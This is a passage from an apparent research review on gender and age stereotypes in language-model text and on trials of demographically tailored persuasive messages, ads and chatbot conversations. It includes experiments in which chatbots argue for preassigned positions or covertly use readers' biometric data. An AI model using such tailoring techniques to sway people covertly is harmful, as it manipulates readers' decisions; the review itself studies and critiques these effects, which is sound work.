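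The distinctive words in Llama's arguments show how common such changes are. "Family" appears 62 times for women and 32 times for men, and "child" appears 31 times for women and four times for men. "Innovation" appears 27 times for men and twice for women, and "freedom" appears 35 times for men and 14 times for women. "Importance" appears 37 times for women and never for men, and "understand" appears 33 times for women and five times for men, so the opening of the carbon-tax argument may well be a formula that Llama used repeatedly. Some words are weaker evidence. Pauli and colleagues give "lead" as an example of agentic language for men, but in the carbon-tax argument it appears in the phrase "could lead to job losses", which has nothing to do with leadership.

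Some of the arguments for women also express agency. In the pair on lowering the voting age, the version for women includes the claims that the change would "empower young women" and help to shape future "female leaders". The version for men includes the point that many 16-year-olds already work and pay taxes. Both are arguments for power over one's own future, with different examples.

Choosing different reasons for different readers may matter more than changing the tone, because it affects which facts people hear. But it is a separate effect from style, and it may explain why the mean differences for Llama's arguments are two or three times as large as those for its messages. The messages are better evidence about style, since a request to swap a lunch shift leaves less room for a change of subject. A fairer test of style in the arguments would give the model a fixed list of reasons to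 present to both audiences.

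## Text about people: letters, biographies, interview answers and stories

Researchers measured agency and warmth in text about people before they measured them in messages to people. In letters, biographies and reviews, earlier models used slightly less agentic language for women than for men. GPT-4o uses fewer assertive words when describing older people, but not fewer words about ability. Persuasive messages show a similar difference by the recipient's gender, but only weak signs of the age pattern.

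### Recommendation letters written by people

The agentic and communal measures used in these audits draw on research into recommendation letters. Wan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of letters for academic jobs by the psychologists Juan Madera, Michelle Hebl and Randi Martin. By their summary, letters for women tended to contain communal adjectives and letters for men agentic ones. Agentic traits included speaking assertively, influencing others and initiating tasks. Communal traits included helping others, caring about their welfare, maintaining relationships and accepting their direction.

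Accepting direction is closer to a lack of agency than to warmth, so a "communal" letter can make someone sound subordinate as well as kind. This may help explain why the 2009 study also found that communal terms went with less favourable hiring decisions, a result cited in *Gender Bias in LLM-generated Interview Responses* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2024).

### Reference letters from ChatGPT and Alpaca

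In the first of two tests in 2023, Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT write 120 letters from prompts that gave little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. Agentic words were more common in letters about men (odds ratio 1.18), and communal words in letters about women (0.91). The ratios for ability, leadership and standout words were only 1.06 to 1.08. The letters contain far more text than Islam's minimal-prompt messages, so these modest ratios are another reason to distrust the extreme ones Islam found with the same nine categories.

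The second test was better controlled because Wan and colleagues swapped the names and genders in Wikipedia biographies, so that the same career belonged to a woman in one prompt and a man in another. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters and Alpaca, an early open model, produced 4,228. A classifier labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. In both models, letters about men had a larger share of agentic sentences (*t* = 10.47 for ChatGPT and 8.42 for Alpaca). If half the letters were about each gender, Cohen's *d* is about 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca, slightly less than the certainty gaps in Islam's climate messages. Letters about men were clearly more formal only in Alpaca, and clearly more positive only in ChatGPT.

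Wan and colleagues also conclude that the models amplified gender bias when they invented details missing from the biography, but their tests on agency do not establish this. For women, they tested whether the invented sentences were less agentic than the full letter, and found that they were. For men, they tested only whether the invented sentences were more agentic, and the *p*-value was 1.00. A one-sided test gives a *p*-value that high when the difference is strongly in the opposite direction, so the invented sentences about men were evidently less agentic too. Invention may have lowered agency equally for both genders.

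### Biographies and professor reviews

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) extended the work to biographies and reviews of professors, using GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Its 5,400 prompts gave each person a name, race and gender, along with an age and occupation or, for professors, a department.

They also built a better classifier. GPT-3.5 rewrote each sentence from a set of biographies in an agentic and a communal version, so the classifier could not learn from these examples that sentences about women are communal. After human checks, 3,724 sentences remained. The new classifier labelled 92% of the test sentences correctly, against 66% for the one from 2023 and 47% for a word list. The word list's score equals the share of communal sentences in the test (174 of 373), so this method evidently labelled every sentence communal,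 perhaps by default when it found no listed word. Word counts like Islam's may therefore miss much of the agentic language in a text.

The classifier also has a drawback: it must label every sentence either agentic or communal, even when a sentence is both, such as one about a woman who founded a food bank. It therefore treats agency and warmth as opposites, although people's ratings of the two are nearly independent.

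For each text, Wan and Chang subtracted the percentage of communal sentences from the percentage of agentic ones. The figures below are the average for men minus the average for women.

| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

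The subtraction doubles the apparent size of the gap. In ChatGPT's biographies, for example, 42.5% of sentences about men were agentic, compared with 38.3% of those about women, a difference of about one sentence in 24. But texts about men were more agentic in all 36 combinations of model, text type and racial group (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian) that Wan and Chang report. Reviews of Black women were the least agentic of all in ChatGPT and Llama 3.

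### Are models more biased than people?

The biographies in Wan and Chang's study do not support their conclusion that models show more gender bias than human writers. The human gap of 10.1 points is larger than ChatGPT's and Llama's and only slightly smaller than Mistral's. The human biographies describe real women and men whose careers differ, which may explain part of that gap. Career differences cannot explain the models' gaps, because the models wrote about imaginary people with the same ages and occupations.

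Wan and Chang could find no large public collection of human letters, so they used the model-written letters from the 2023 study for comparison. Those letters had a smaller gender gap, perhaps because the prompts supplied a full biography and left less for the models to fill in. If so, context reduced the gender difference, whereas Islam claims that context amplifies such differences.

The professor reviews are the best evidence for the conclusion, since all three models had gaps several times larger than the gap in real student reviews. But the human figure is uncertain because it comes from 2,069 reviews of men and only 447 of women, and because the gap varied by field, from 44 points in accounting, which had 20 reviews of women, to −21 in fine arts, where women's reviews were more agentic.

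The models also wrote more communally than people did about both genders. Even ChatGPT's biographies of men had a smaller share of agentic sentences (42.5%) than human biographies of women (63.8%), so much of the difference between model and human text is unrelated to gender.

### Interview answers

Kong and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude answer five common interview questions in the first person for applicants to 60 jobs, using popular first names and pronouns to indicate gender. They compared the answers on 51 measures from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories.

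Answers for men were longer and scored higher on power, achievement and analytical thinking. Answers for women contained more personal pronouns, politeness and emotion. Most differences went in the same direction for all three models and all five questions. However, the questions are not really independent tests. The researchers read a sample of answers about the applicant's greatest weakness and found that 98% described a strength, so answers to different questions had much the same content.

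An interview answer is persuasive text because it aims to win over an employer. These results are therefore evidence of how models write persuasive text for a woman or a man to deliver, but not of how that text changes with the employer's gender.

### Generated resumes

Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger* describes a 2025 study in *Nature* by Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues. They had ChatGPT write resumes for 54 occupations using 16 female and 16 male names, with nearly 17,300 resumes per gender. The women in these resumes were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less experience. Women and men in the actual American workforce are about the same age.

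ChatGPT then scored the resumes from 1 to 100 and gave women's resumes lower scores. This may be partly reasonable, because it had invented less extensive careers for the women. Age also mattered, since young men's resumes scored lower than young women's. In an article from Stanford University (2025), Guilbeault suggests that stereotypes can enter at many points when a model determines what makes a good candidate. For a construction job, it might emphasise the ability to fix things, which people associate with men.

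In the resume study, the only sign of gender in the prompts was a name, and that was enough to change the text. A recipient's first name could therefore change a message too, although no one has shown that it does so as much as the word "female" does.

### Gender in newer models

Newer models have since replaced those in the audits of letters and interview answers, and later evidence on gender is mixed. The 2026 career essays written under neutral instructions show a small gender difference, less than half that in the 2023 letters, but the tasks and measures differ, so this does not prove that models have improved. The stories in Fang's 2025 study still contained many stereotypes, though the prompts were meant to bring them out.

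The wording of the prompt also matters. Kong and colleagues cite another study in which ChatGPT wrote recommendation letters with stereotyped language in response to some prompts and the reverse in response to others.

### Descriptions of people aged 10 to 90

Reports that models describe people as warmer and less assertive with age come mainly from Hong and Choi (2025), *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI's GPT 4o model*. They gave GPT-4o the prompt "Describe the personality of a [AGE]-year-old person" for ages 10 to 90 in steps of ten, and collected 100 descriptions for each age. They then counted words from four lists, one for each part of agency (assertiveness and ability) and warmth (sociability and morality).

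Positive words for assertiveness fell from 1,261 in the descriptions of 10-year-olds to 398 in those of 90-year-olds. The figures below show positive words of each kind as a share of all words, for four adult ages.

| Age | Assertiveness | Ability | Sociability | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0% | 6.1% | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| 40 | 6.4% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| 60 | 4.8% | 10.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
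| 80 | 2.9% | 9.2% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

Only the drop in assertiveness fits the usual stereotype of older people well. GPT-4o used more words for ability when describing people aged 80 than people aged 20. It described older people as capable but lacking drive, a difference that a single competence score would hide. Sociability hardly changed with age among adults, while morality words became more common mainly between ages 20 and 40.

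Hong and Choi also scored whole sentences for warmth and competence. Warmth was lowest at ages 10 and 20, peaked at 40 and then declined slightly, so the common summary that descriptions grow warmer with age holds only up to 40. Competence peaked at 30 and fell steadily from 60, but one low-scoring sentence was about valuing relationships over career ambitions, which describes a change of priorities rather than a lack of skill.

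The researchers chose the prompt to be neutral, but a model given only a person's age can do little except generalise about people of that age. Its descriptions show which generalisations it can make, but not how much it would rely on them if it were given more information about the person.

In a follow-up, *A comparative study of age-related stereotypes*, Hong and Choi gave the same prompt to GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model in November 2025. Both models described people over 60 as warmer but less competent than younger people, and as having fewer ambitions. For the older group, DeepSeek used fewer warm words than GPT-4o and more words such as "quiet".

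### Answers about ageing and stories for older adults

Age stereotypes also appear when models answer questions. *Examining Age-Bias and Stereotypes of Aging in LLMs* (2025) reports stereotypes about technological skill, decline and suitable jobs, even in answers with no explicit bias. When Belotti and colleagues interviewed chatbots, the chatbots described similar functions as "tips" for the young and "assistance" for the old. They also associated younger users with creativity and exploration, and older users with simplification and health advice.

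The most recent study, *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The models were prompted for a story on one of 22 everyday topics "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". Claude Opus 5.5 then recorded who solved the main problem and who helped, without being told the prompt or which model had written the story.

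Main characters in stories for older adults got help about as often as those in stories for younger adults, but more of it came from other generations. Someone from another generation helped the main character in 55% of stories for older adults and 30% of those for younger adults. Adding help from people of the character's own age brings the totals to about 63% and 60%, so the first gap alone doesn't show that older characters were more dependent. Older characters rarely had a friend of their own age to turn to, and the person who helped them sometimes made decisions for them. In one story, a daughter renovates her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad".

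Older characters solved the main problem themselves in 46% of stories, against 57% for younger characters, but the difference was not statistically significant. It came from Llama (33% against 64%), while Gemini and GPT-5 showed almost none. More subtly, some stories treat an older person's success as surprising, including the one about Margaret that gives the paper its title.

These prompts are unusually similar to those for targeted messages, because "a story for an older adult" names a reader. Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that this wording is ambiguous, but the models nearly always wrote about someone of that age, with a median age of 72. When the prompt said only "for a person", the median age was 30, which suggests that the models default to a young adult.

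### From descriptions to messages

Calling a woman warm in a letter makes a claim about her, while writing to her warmly reflects a guess about what will persuade her. A writer's stereotype of a group doesn't determine how they will address its members. Someone who thinks older people lack initiative might urge them on with commands or might avoid pressing them.

Text about people and text addressed to them show mostly the same gender differences. The models in the letter and biography audits described men more agentically and women more communally, and the thirteen models in Pauli and colleagues' study addressed men and women with the same contrast. Word counts give weaker support, since Islam found a significant difference in agency only in GPT-4o. The two kinds of text differ on formality, as the climate messages showed.

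GPT-4o used less than half as many assertive words to describe 80-year-olds as 20-year-olds, but its climate messages to readers over 65 scored only slightly lower on agency than those to readers aged 18–24. Hong and Choi counted nouns and adjectives, while Islam counted verbs, so the comparison is only rough. A better test would be to have the same model describe a 70-year-old and write to one, and then to score both texts in the same way.

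Audits of how models describe people provide little evidence about certainty, the one measure on which all three of Islam's models differed by gender. Researchers have usually scored letters and biographies for traits, not for how firmly the writer makes a claim. Kong and colleagues' categories include tentative and certain language, but the main differences they describe are in other categories.

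The link between communal language in letters and hiring also doesn't apply to persuasive messages, because nobody uses a fundraising appeal to judge its recipient the way an employer uses a letter to judge an applicant. The part of a message most like such a letter is a compliment, because it describes the person reading it.

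## Experiments and ad campaigns: whether the tailoring changes readers

The audits show that models word messages slightly differently for women and men, but not whether readers respond differently. Most trials that tailored text to readers' demographics found little or no gain over a good untargeted text. Two studies from 2026 found a gain, but neither isolated the effect of gender or age. The evidence on warmth, hedging and forcefulness comes mainly from conversations with chatbots, and suggests differences as small as those in the audits would have very small effects on an average reader.

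### Ads tailored by gender or age

El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailored ads on real users of Meta's platforms. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small Llama 3.1 model write ads for 20 articles in the *Guardian*, aimed at women, men, people aged 18–24 or people aged 55 and over. The first ads varied widely in how much they were tailored, and more detailed prompts did not help. The researchers therefore sorted the models' habits into three methods and asked for each one separately:

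- Linguistic tailoring changes the tone, style or form of address, as in "Men, conquer Europe's toughest trek!"
- Conceptual tailoring adds themes that are not in the article, such as nostalgia for older readers.
- Contextual tailoring picks out parts of the article that might suit the group, such as physical challenge for men and scenery for women.

The models wrote 720 tailored ads and 60 untargeted ones. GPT-4o scored them all, and the researchers chose high-scoring ads for a single article about hiking the GR20 trail across Corsica.

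They then ran four tests in the United Kingdom, one for each group. Each test compared five versions of the ad: a picture with no text, an untargeted text and the three tailored texts. Every version had the same picture and a budget of €20 a day for three days, and reached between 482 and 816 people. The table gives the percentage who engaged with the ad by liking, sharing, commenting on or saving it.

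| Group | Picture only | Untargeted | Linguistic | Conceptual | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| 55+ | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

In a regression, none of the three methods had a significant overall effect. The only clear effect was that linguistic tailoring reduced engagement among older people (*p* = 0.004). However, the regression evidently pools the four tests, since it covers 12,586 people and the tests together reached 12,720. The result for older people would then combine older women who saw "Women, escape the everyday!" with people who saw the ad for "Fellow adventurers (55+)". In the test for over-55s alone, the linguistic ad did about as well as the picture and five points worse than the untargeted text.

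The regression also uses the picture as its baseline, although the untargeted text is the better comparison for judging tailoring. Against that text, linguistic tailoring gained six points among both women and young adults, but lost two among men and five among over-55s. A simple calculation from the rounded percentages puts the gaps for women, young adults and over-55s at about 2.4 standard errors each, below the roughly 2.9 needed after correcting for the twelve possible comparisons. The study provides no firm evidence of a benefit, but it can't rule out a benefit of several points for some groups.

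The ads also contained little of the contrast between agency and warmth that the audits found. The linguistic ads for women and for men both urge the reader to conquer the trek, and the contextual ads for both promise an escape from the "mental grind". Different models wrote different versions, so a gap between two methods could be partly due to differences between Gemini and GPT-4o.

### What Meta's delivery system does to the comparison

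Meta's testing tool gives each version of an ad a separate audience, but its delivery system then selects who in that audience sees it, favouring people it predicts will engage. Two versions can therefore reach different kinds of people. If the linguistic ad for women went mostly to keen hikers, it would get more engagement even if its text were no better, so El Fraihi and colleagues do not treat their results as the causal effect of the wording.

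The tailored ads often cost less per engagement. Among young adults, the linguistic version cost €0.10 per engagement and the untargeted version €0.13, and Meta estimated from simulations that the linguistic version had an 88% chance of beating the other four. An advertiser might therefore prefer tailored text even without evidence that it persuades readers.

In a second experiment, the researchers measured the delivery system directly by running 30 identical copies of each ad for 12 hours, this time with no restriction on gender or age. The audience for the picture alone was 63% male. Adding the linguistic text for women lowered this to 54%, and adding the linguistic text for men raised it to 64%. The contextual text for young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%.

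Tailoring backfired for older people, who made up 14% of the audience for the picture alone but only 8% for the linguistic and conceptual ads meant for them. The conceptual ad praised "the thrill of adventure and the joy of nature" without mentioning age. The experiment had no untargeted text, so some of these shifts may come from adding any text at all, but they show that an ad's wording can change who sees it as well as how they respond.

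### What people said they preferred

El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the four texts to 200 people from each group, outside Meta's system, and asked which appealed to them most. About 42% of both men and women chose the untargeted text, while only 9% of men and 13% of women chose the linguistic one. Young adults also preferred the untargeted text (37%), but over-55s did not, with 15% choosing it and 29% choosing the conceptual text.

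These answers predicted engagement poorly. Women and young adults engaged most with the linguistic ads, which few of them chose in the survey and which GPT-4o had rated the least persuasive type on average. Over-55s also overestimated how many of their peers would prefer the linguistic ad, with 38% saying it would appeal to people like them but only 23% preferring it themselves.

Neither measure shows persuasion. Someone may like an ad without reading the article or planning a hike, and may choose the most appealing of four texts without changing their mind.

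### GPT-4's targeted political messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) measured opinions directly and assigned readers at random. The 8,587 American participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including age, gender, education, religion and party. Most then read a message of about 200 words written by GPT-4 on one of four political issues, while a control group read nothing.

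In the targeted condition, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine of the reader's attributes, chosen at random. It was instructed to use them to choose "arguments, tone, and style" without mentioning the attributes themselves. This kind of tailoring is closer to what the audits tested than an ad that begins by addressing "Women" is. Other participants got an untargeted message, or one tailored to attributes they did not have.

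Averaged over the four issues, untargeted messages raised support by 6.20 percentage points and correctly targeted ones by 4.83, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.226). Messages tailored to the wrong attributes raised it by 3.12 points, significantly less than untargeted ones. Correctly targeted messages did significantly worse than untargeted ones on two issues, sanctions against China (7.29 versus 11.94 points) and support for NATO (5.62 versus 8.37).

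Messages based on nine attributes were no more persuasive than messages based on one, and no attribute, including age and gender, worked better than the others. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have reduced groups to stereotypes and written messages that put readers off, or that the best case for a policy may be much the same for everyone.

The effect of targeting did not differ significantly between women and men. It did differ by age, and targeted messages persuaded people aged 46 and over more than they persuaded younger people. This doesn't show that telling GPT-4 their age helped, because most of the targeted messages used several other attributes. Testing that would require a trial that varied only the stated age.

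The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against taking the overall result as proof that AI can't tailor messages effectively. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and described their estimate as a possible lower bound. They had tested one model, with one style of prompt, in July 2023.

### Newer trials with demographic information

In most later trials, demographic tailoring added little to persuasion. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that targeted messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. According to PsyPost (2026), the model received all the demographic data that participants had provided.

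A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small gain from personalisation. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

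Even the 0.43 points do not measure demographic tailoring, because all three methods gave the model the participant's initial opinion and their reasons for it. Only two added age, gender, party and other details. Any benefit may have come from knowing what the person already thought.

Results for donation appeals are mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted Americans into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Participants read six short posts for cancer charities, some by GPT-4.5 and some by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Each saw posts that were untargeted, tailored to their own group, or tailored to a contrasting one.

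In the first study, with 658 participants, tailoring to the right group did not significantly increase donations, but tailoring to the wrong group reduced them. In the second, with 642 participants, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for untargeted posts. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to only about a quarter of a cent per post.

That gain may come more from the human writers than from GPT-4.5. The second study reused the AI posts from the first but recruited new writers, who tailored appeals to people like themselves. Participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and untargeted posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7). However, the test for a difference between human and AI posts was not significant, so the explanation remains uncertain.

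Wrong tailoring had a clearer effect on the ratings of AI posts, which fell to 4.55. But these posts were written for people who differed from the reader in all four attributes, so a young, left-leaning atheist might dislike a post written for an older, religious conservative for reasons other than age.

The clearest benefit of tailoring comes from a trial of financial advice. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three shares, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking assigned in advance. For half the participants, it tied each reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, age, income or household, and appealed to their values. Of these participants, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. They also had about twice the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio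 2.04).

They did not rate the chatbot as more likeable, trustworthy or correct, although they did say it had influenced them more. Ratings of a message can therefore fail to reflect a change in decisions, which is a problem for trials that measure only how persuasive readers find a text.

This trial may have found a benefit when others did not for several reasons. Income and age matter more to an investment than to a view on NATO. The three shares were chosen to be about equally attractive, so participants may have needed little persuading to reorder them. The chatbot also knew far more about participants than their gender and age. The result shows that tailored reasons can sway people, but not that adding "female" or "aged 65" to a prompt would be enough.

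### Tailoring to personality or opinion

Some of the strongest claims for AI tailoring concern psychological traits. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT matched messages to traits such as personality or political ideology. Readers found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones and were willing to pay or donate more. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political ads matched to personality in four studies, and readers rated the matched ads as more persuasive.

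Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait should work only if the trait matters to the person. By this reasoning, a model that writes warmly to every woman will fail with the many who don't think of gender when they consider a tax or a lunch shift. Tailoring the text to a particular reader known to be sociable or anxious would work better.

Tailoring to political opinions has a weaker record. Behl and Zarbock (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Targeted Political Messaging*, had GPT-4o argue against the views of 271 German speakers, basing some messages on a profile of the reader's political values. Agreement afterwards averaged 3.05 out of 9 for targeted messages and 3.22 for untargeted ones, not a significant difference.

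An older targeting method uses data on how people respond to messages rather than a model's guess. Behl and Zarbock cite a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which targeting by party affiliation made messages about 70% more persuasive on single issues. Co-author David Rand told MIT News that targeting often helps but is "clearly not mind control". Party affiliation is also much more closely related to political opinion than gender or age is.

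### Warm against neutral wording

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, varied warmth while keeping the arguments the same. They asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to judge a budget that experts had recommended for a fictional flood barrier. GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In the warm version, it added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". In a separate variation, it explained its points with analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

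The plain version was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and analogies alone each reduced the loss of confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Combining the two was nearly as persuasive as the plain version. Neither change had a detectable effect on decisions. In every condition, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

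The 7-point effect of warmth is only just significant (*p* = 0.031), and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the answers' length and readability. Emojis are also an unusual way to show warmth, different from a message that looks forward to "quality time together", and they may have looked unprofessional in advice about flooding.

The effect of warmth probably depends on the task. Yazan and colleagues cite earlier work where readers who wanted to be accurate were persuaded more by competent but cold sources than by warm but incompetent ones. They also cite evidence that warm and competent chatbots bring in more donations. The warmer style that Pauli and colleagues found in messages to women could therefore strengthen an appeal to a friend but weaken an argument for a new tax.

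### Hedged and forceful wording

There is some evidence that hedging weakens a message. Yazan and colleagues summarise an experiment with an AI search engine in which first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered users' trust in the system and their agreement with its answers. But Islam's audit counts even the "can" in "Together, we can" as a hedge, and that expresses much less doubt than an explicit "I'm not sure".

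Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Peter Ruijten in which a dominant style made an AI system more persuasive but less liked. If the same holds for written messages, the more direct style used for men would make the messages slightly more persuasive but slightly less pleasing to them. In a message to a sibling or a boss, being liked may matter more than persuading the reader.

Rahman and colleagues' own trial also varied style. For half the participants, GPT-5.4 matched its tone, punctuation, length and hedging to their personality. The matching had no reliable effect on their rankings. Because these features changed together, and in different directions for different people, the trial can't isolate the effect of hedging.

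*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) provides a weaker hint about directness. In the study, 24 participants debated a chatbot that sometimes had secret access to their heart rate and pupil size. Before they learned of this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Across all the conversations, 68% of its replies contained question marks when it had the data, compared with 92% when it didn't. The more declarative style might have made it more persuasive, but the chatbot was also adjusting its tone to each person's apparent state.

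### Do women, men and older people respond differently?

These style trials mostly report averages over all readers, so they do not show whether a hedge or a warm phrase affects women and men differently. They also did not test the simplified or overly familiar speech that people sometimes use with older adults. The ads for over-55s are only loosely related to such speech. One openly addressed the reader's age, but the ads invited older people to take on a difficult trek, which is not patronising.

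A model's style choices may therefore not match what its readers want. Women might find warmth persuasive, irrelevant or condescending, and their reaction might depend on whether the message comes from a friend or a campaign. A style could also persuade readers while making them feel less respected, so a trial should measure both effects.

### What gaps of this size could do to a reader

The certainty gap in Islam's climate messages is roughly what we would see if one woman in eight received a hedge where a man would not. Suppose that an unhedged message moves opinion by 6.2 points on a 100-point scale, as GPT-4's untargeted political messages did, and that a hedge removes a fifth of this effect, or 1.24 points. The fifth is an assumption, and probably too high for a word like "can". Averaged over all women, the loss would be 1.24 / 8 = 0.155 points.

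A similar calculation for warmth gives a larger but still modest figure. The average difference in Llama's messages was equivalent to about one woman in five receiving a slightly more affectionate text. If that text had the full 7-point effect of the greetings, praise and emojis in Yazan and colleagues' trial, the average would shift by 1.4 points. A slight difference in affection would presumably have a much smaller effect, which could be in either direction.

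The different reasons Llama gave women and men could matter more than its tone, since the financial trial suggests that linking reasons to a reader's life can change decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If the more factual style used for men adds a claim or two, it might have a bigger effect than leaving out a hedge. However, the 0.3-point figure is a correlation from long conversations and may not apply to a three-sentence message.

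To measure the effect of the gap between messages for women and for men, researchers could have a model write each message for a woman, for a man and for an unspecified reader, then assign the versions at random. Some women would read the message meant for men, and some men the message meant for women. The existing trials come close, but in the field study women saw only ads for women or for everyone, and the donation study changed age, politics and religion along with gender. The same design would work for age, with younger and older people reading each other's messages. Either experiment would have to run outside any ad platform that chooses who sees each ad.

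A second experiment could isolate the style by taking one message and adding or removing only the hedges, the warm phrases or the commands. This would also need far fewer people than waiting for the models' own small differences to show up. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group needs about

*n* = 16 × (*σ* / *δ*)²

people, where *σ* is the standard deviation of their opinions. If *σ* is 25 points, detecting the 1.24-point effect of a hedge takes about 6,500 people per group. Detecting the average loss of 0.155 points would take more than 400,000. Testing whether a hedge affects women and men differently, by the same 1.24 points, would take about 52,000 people in total, which is fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their study of political conversations.

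## Experiments on causes and corrections

Researchers do not yet know why models write more warmly to women or more casually to young adults. Training text, later tuning and the wording of prompts are plausible causes, but experiments have isolated only the effect of prompts, and mostly in text other than persuasive messages. Neither main study of targeted messages tested a way to correct these differences. In tests on letters, biographies and reviews, asking a model to be fair sometimes widened the gender gap, while rewriting selected sentences reduced it more reliably.

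### Candidate causes

A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of human writing. If the advertisements, cards and emails in that collection are warmer to women than to men, a model that predicts them well will reproduce the difference. Pauli and colleagues connect their results to research on how women learn to speak more emotionally, politely and tentatively than men, but that research doesn't cover how people write to women.

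Some human text about people contains the pattern. In the human biographies that Wan and Chang analysed, the gender gap in agency was largest in male-dominated occupations such as pastor, architect and software engineer. This correlation does not show that models learned their style from such text. ChatGPT's savings slogans for men, women and the over-40s sound like advertising copy, but the resemblance does not prove that the model learned the style from advertising. A proper test would train one model with gendered and age-typed advertising and another without it, then compare their messages.

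The second possible cause is post-training, in which developers tune a model on sample answers and on ratings of its replies. If raters prefer messages that seem written for a particular reader, tuning will reward tailoring. When a prompt gives only the reader's gender or age, the model has little except stereotypes on which to base that tailoring.

Comparing a base model (one that has had no post-training) with its tuned version would test whether the contrast between warmth for women and agency for men comes from tuning. All thirteen models in Pauli and colleagues' study were tuned. The study's closest comparison is between Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Tülu 3 70B, which share a base model but had different post-training. Both showed the contrast, so it does not depend on one company's tuning. It could still come from the shared base model or from similar tuning goals.

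Base models do not reliably follow instructions, but they do continue text, so a researcher could give them the opening of a letter to a sister or a brother. A difference between the letters would suggest that the training text is the cause if it appeared in the base model, or post-training if it appeared only in the tuned model.

Prompts are the third possible cause. Islam asked models to tailor their text, as did Pauli and colleagues. The experiment with career essays showed that deliberately biased instructions can greatly enlarge a gender difference.

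In *Identity by Design?*, Rampazzo, Ghanbari Haez and colleagues had thirteen models play a psychologist who writes profiles of other experts. They varied a single word to describe the psychologist as male, female, non-binary or with no gender. According to GPT-4o mini, the profiles often seemed to match the psychologist's gender, although the prompt gave the experts no gender. A gender word can therefore affect text about someone else. The match was stronger when the prompt used a theory of personality traits, and theories of thinking led to less emotional language.

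### Evidence from inside models

As a model reads a prompt, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, its internal state. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact from this state. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes to detect the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of people talking to Llama-2-Chat. If *x* is the internal state and *θ* the probe's weights, the estimate that the user is an older adult, for example, is

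*σ*(*x* · *θ*),

where *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers then altered the state by adding a multiple of the weights from a second "control" probe, so that *x* became *x* + *Nθ*control. The control probe changed the model's behaviour more effectively than the probe that detected the attribute most accurately. They suggest that moving along the more accurate probe's direction pushed the model into states it does not normally have.

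In *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), probes detected users' attributes from the model's internal state with 94% to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only short sequences of words from the same conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal those attributes, so the words alone were enough to identify them. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

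Garg's remedy is to measure how much of the available room for improvement a probe achieves:

*U* = (*R* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*),

where *R* is the probe's accuracy, *F* the accuracy possible from the words alone, and *C* the highest possible accuracy. For the targeted messages in the two main studies, this leaves no room at all. The prompt contains "female" or "male", so a simple word search would be right every time. *F* and *C* would both be 1, and even a perfect probe would reveal nothing new. Only altering the internal state could show whether it affects the message.

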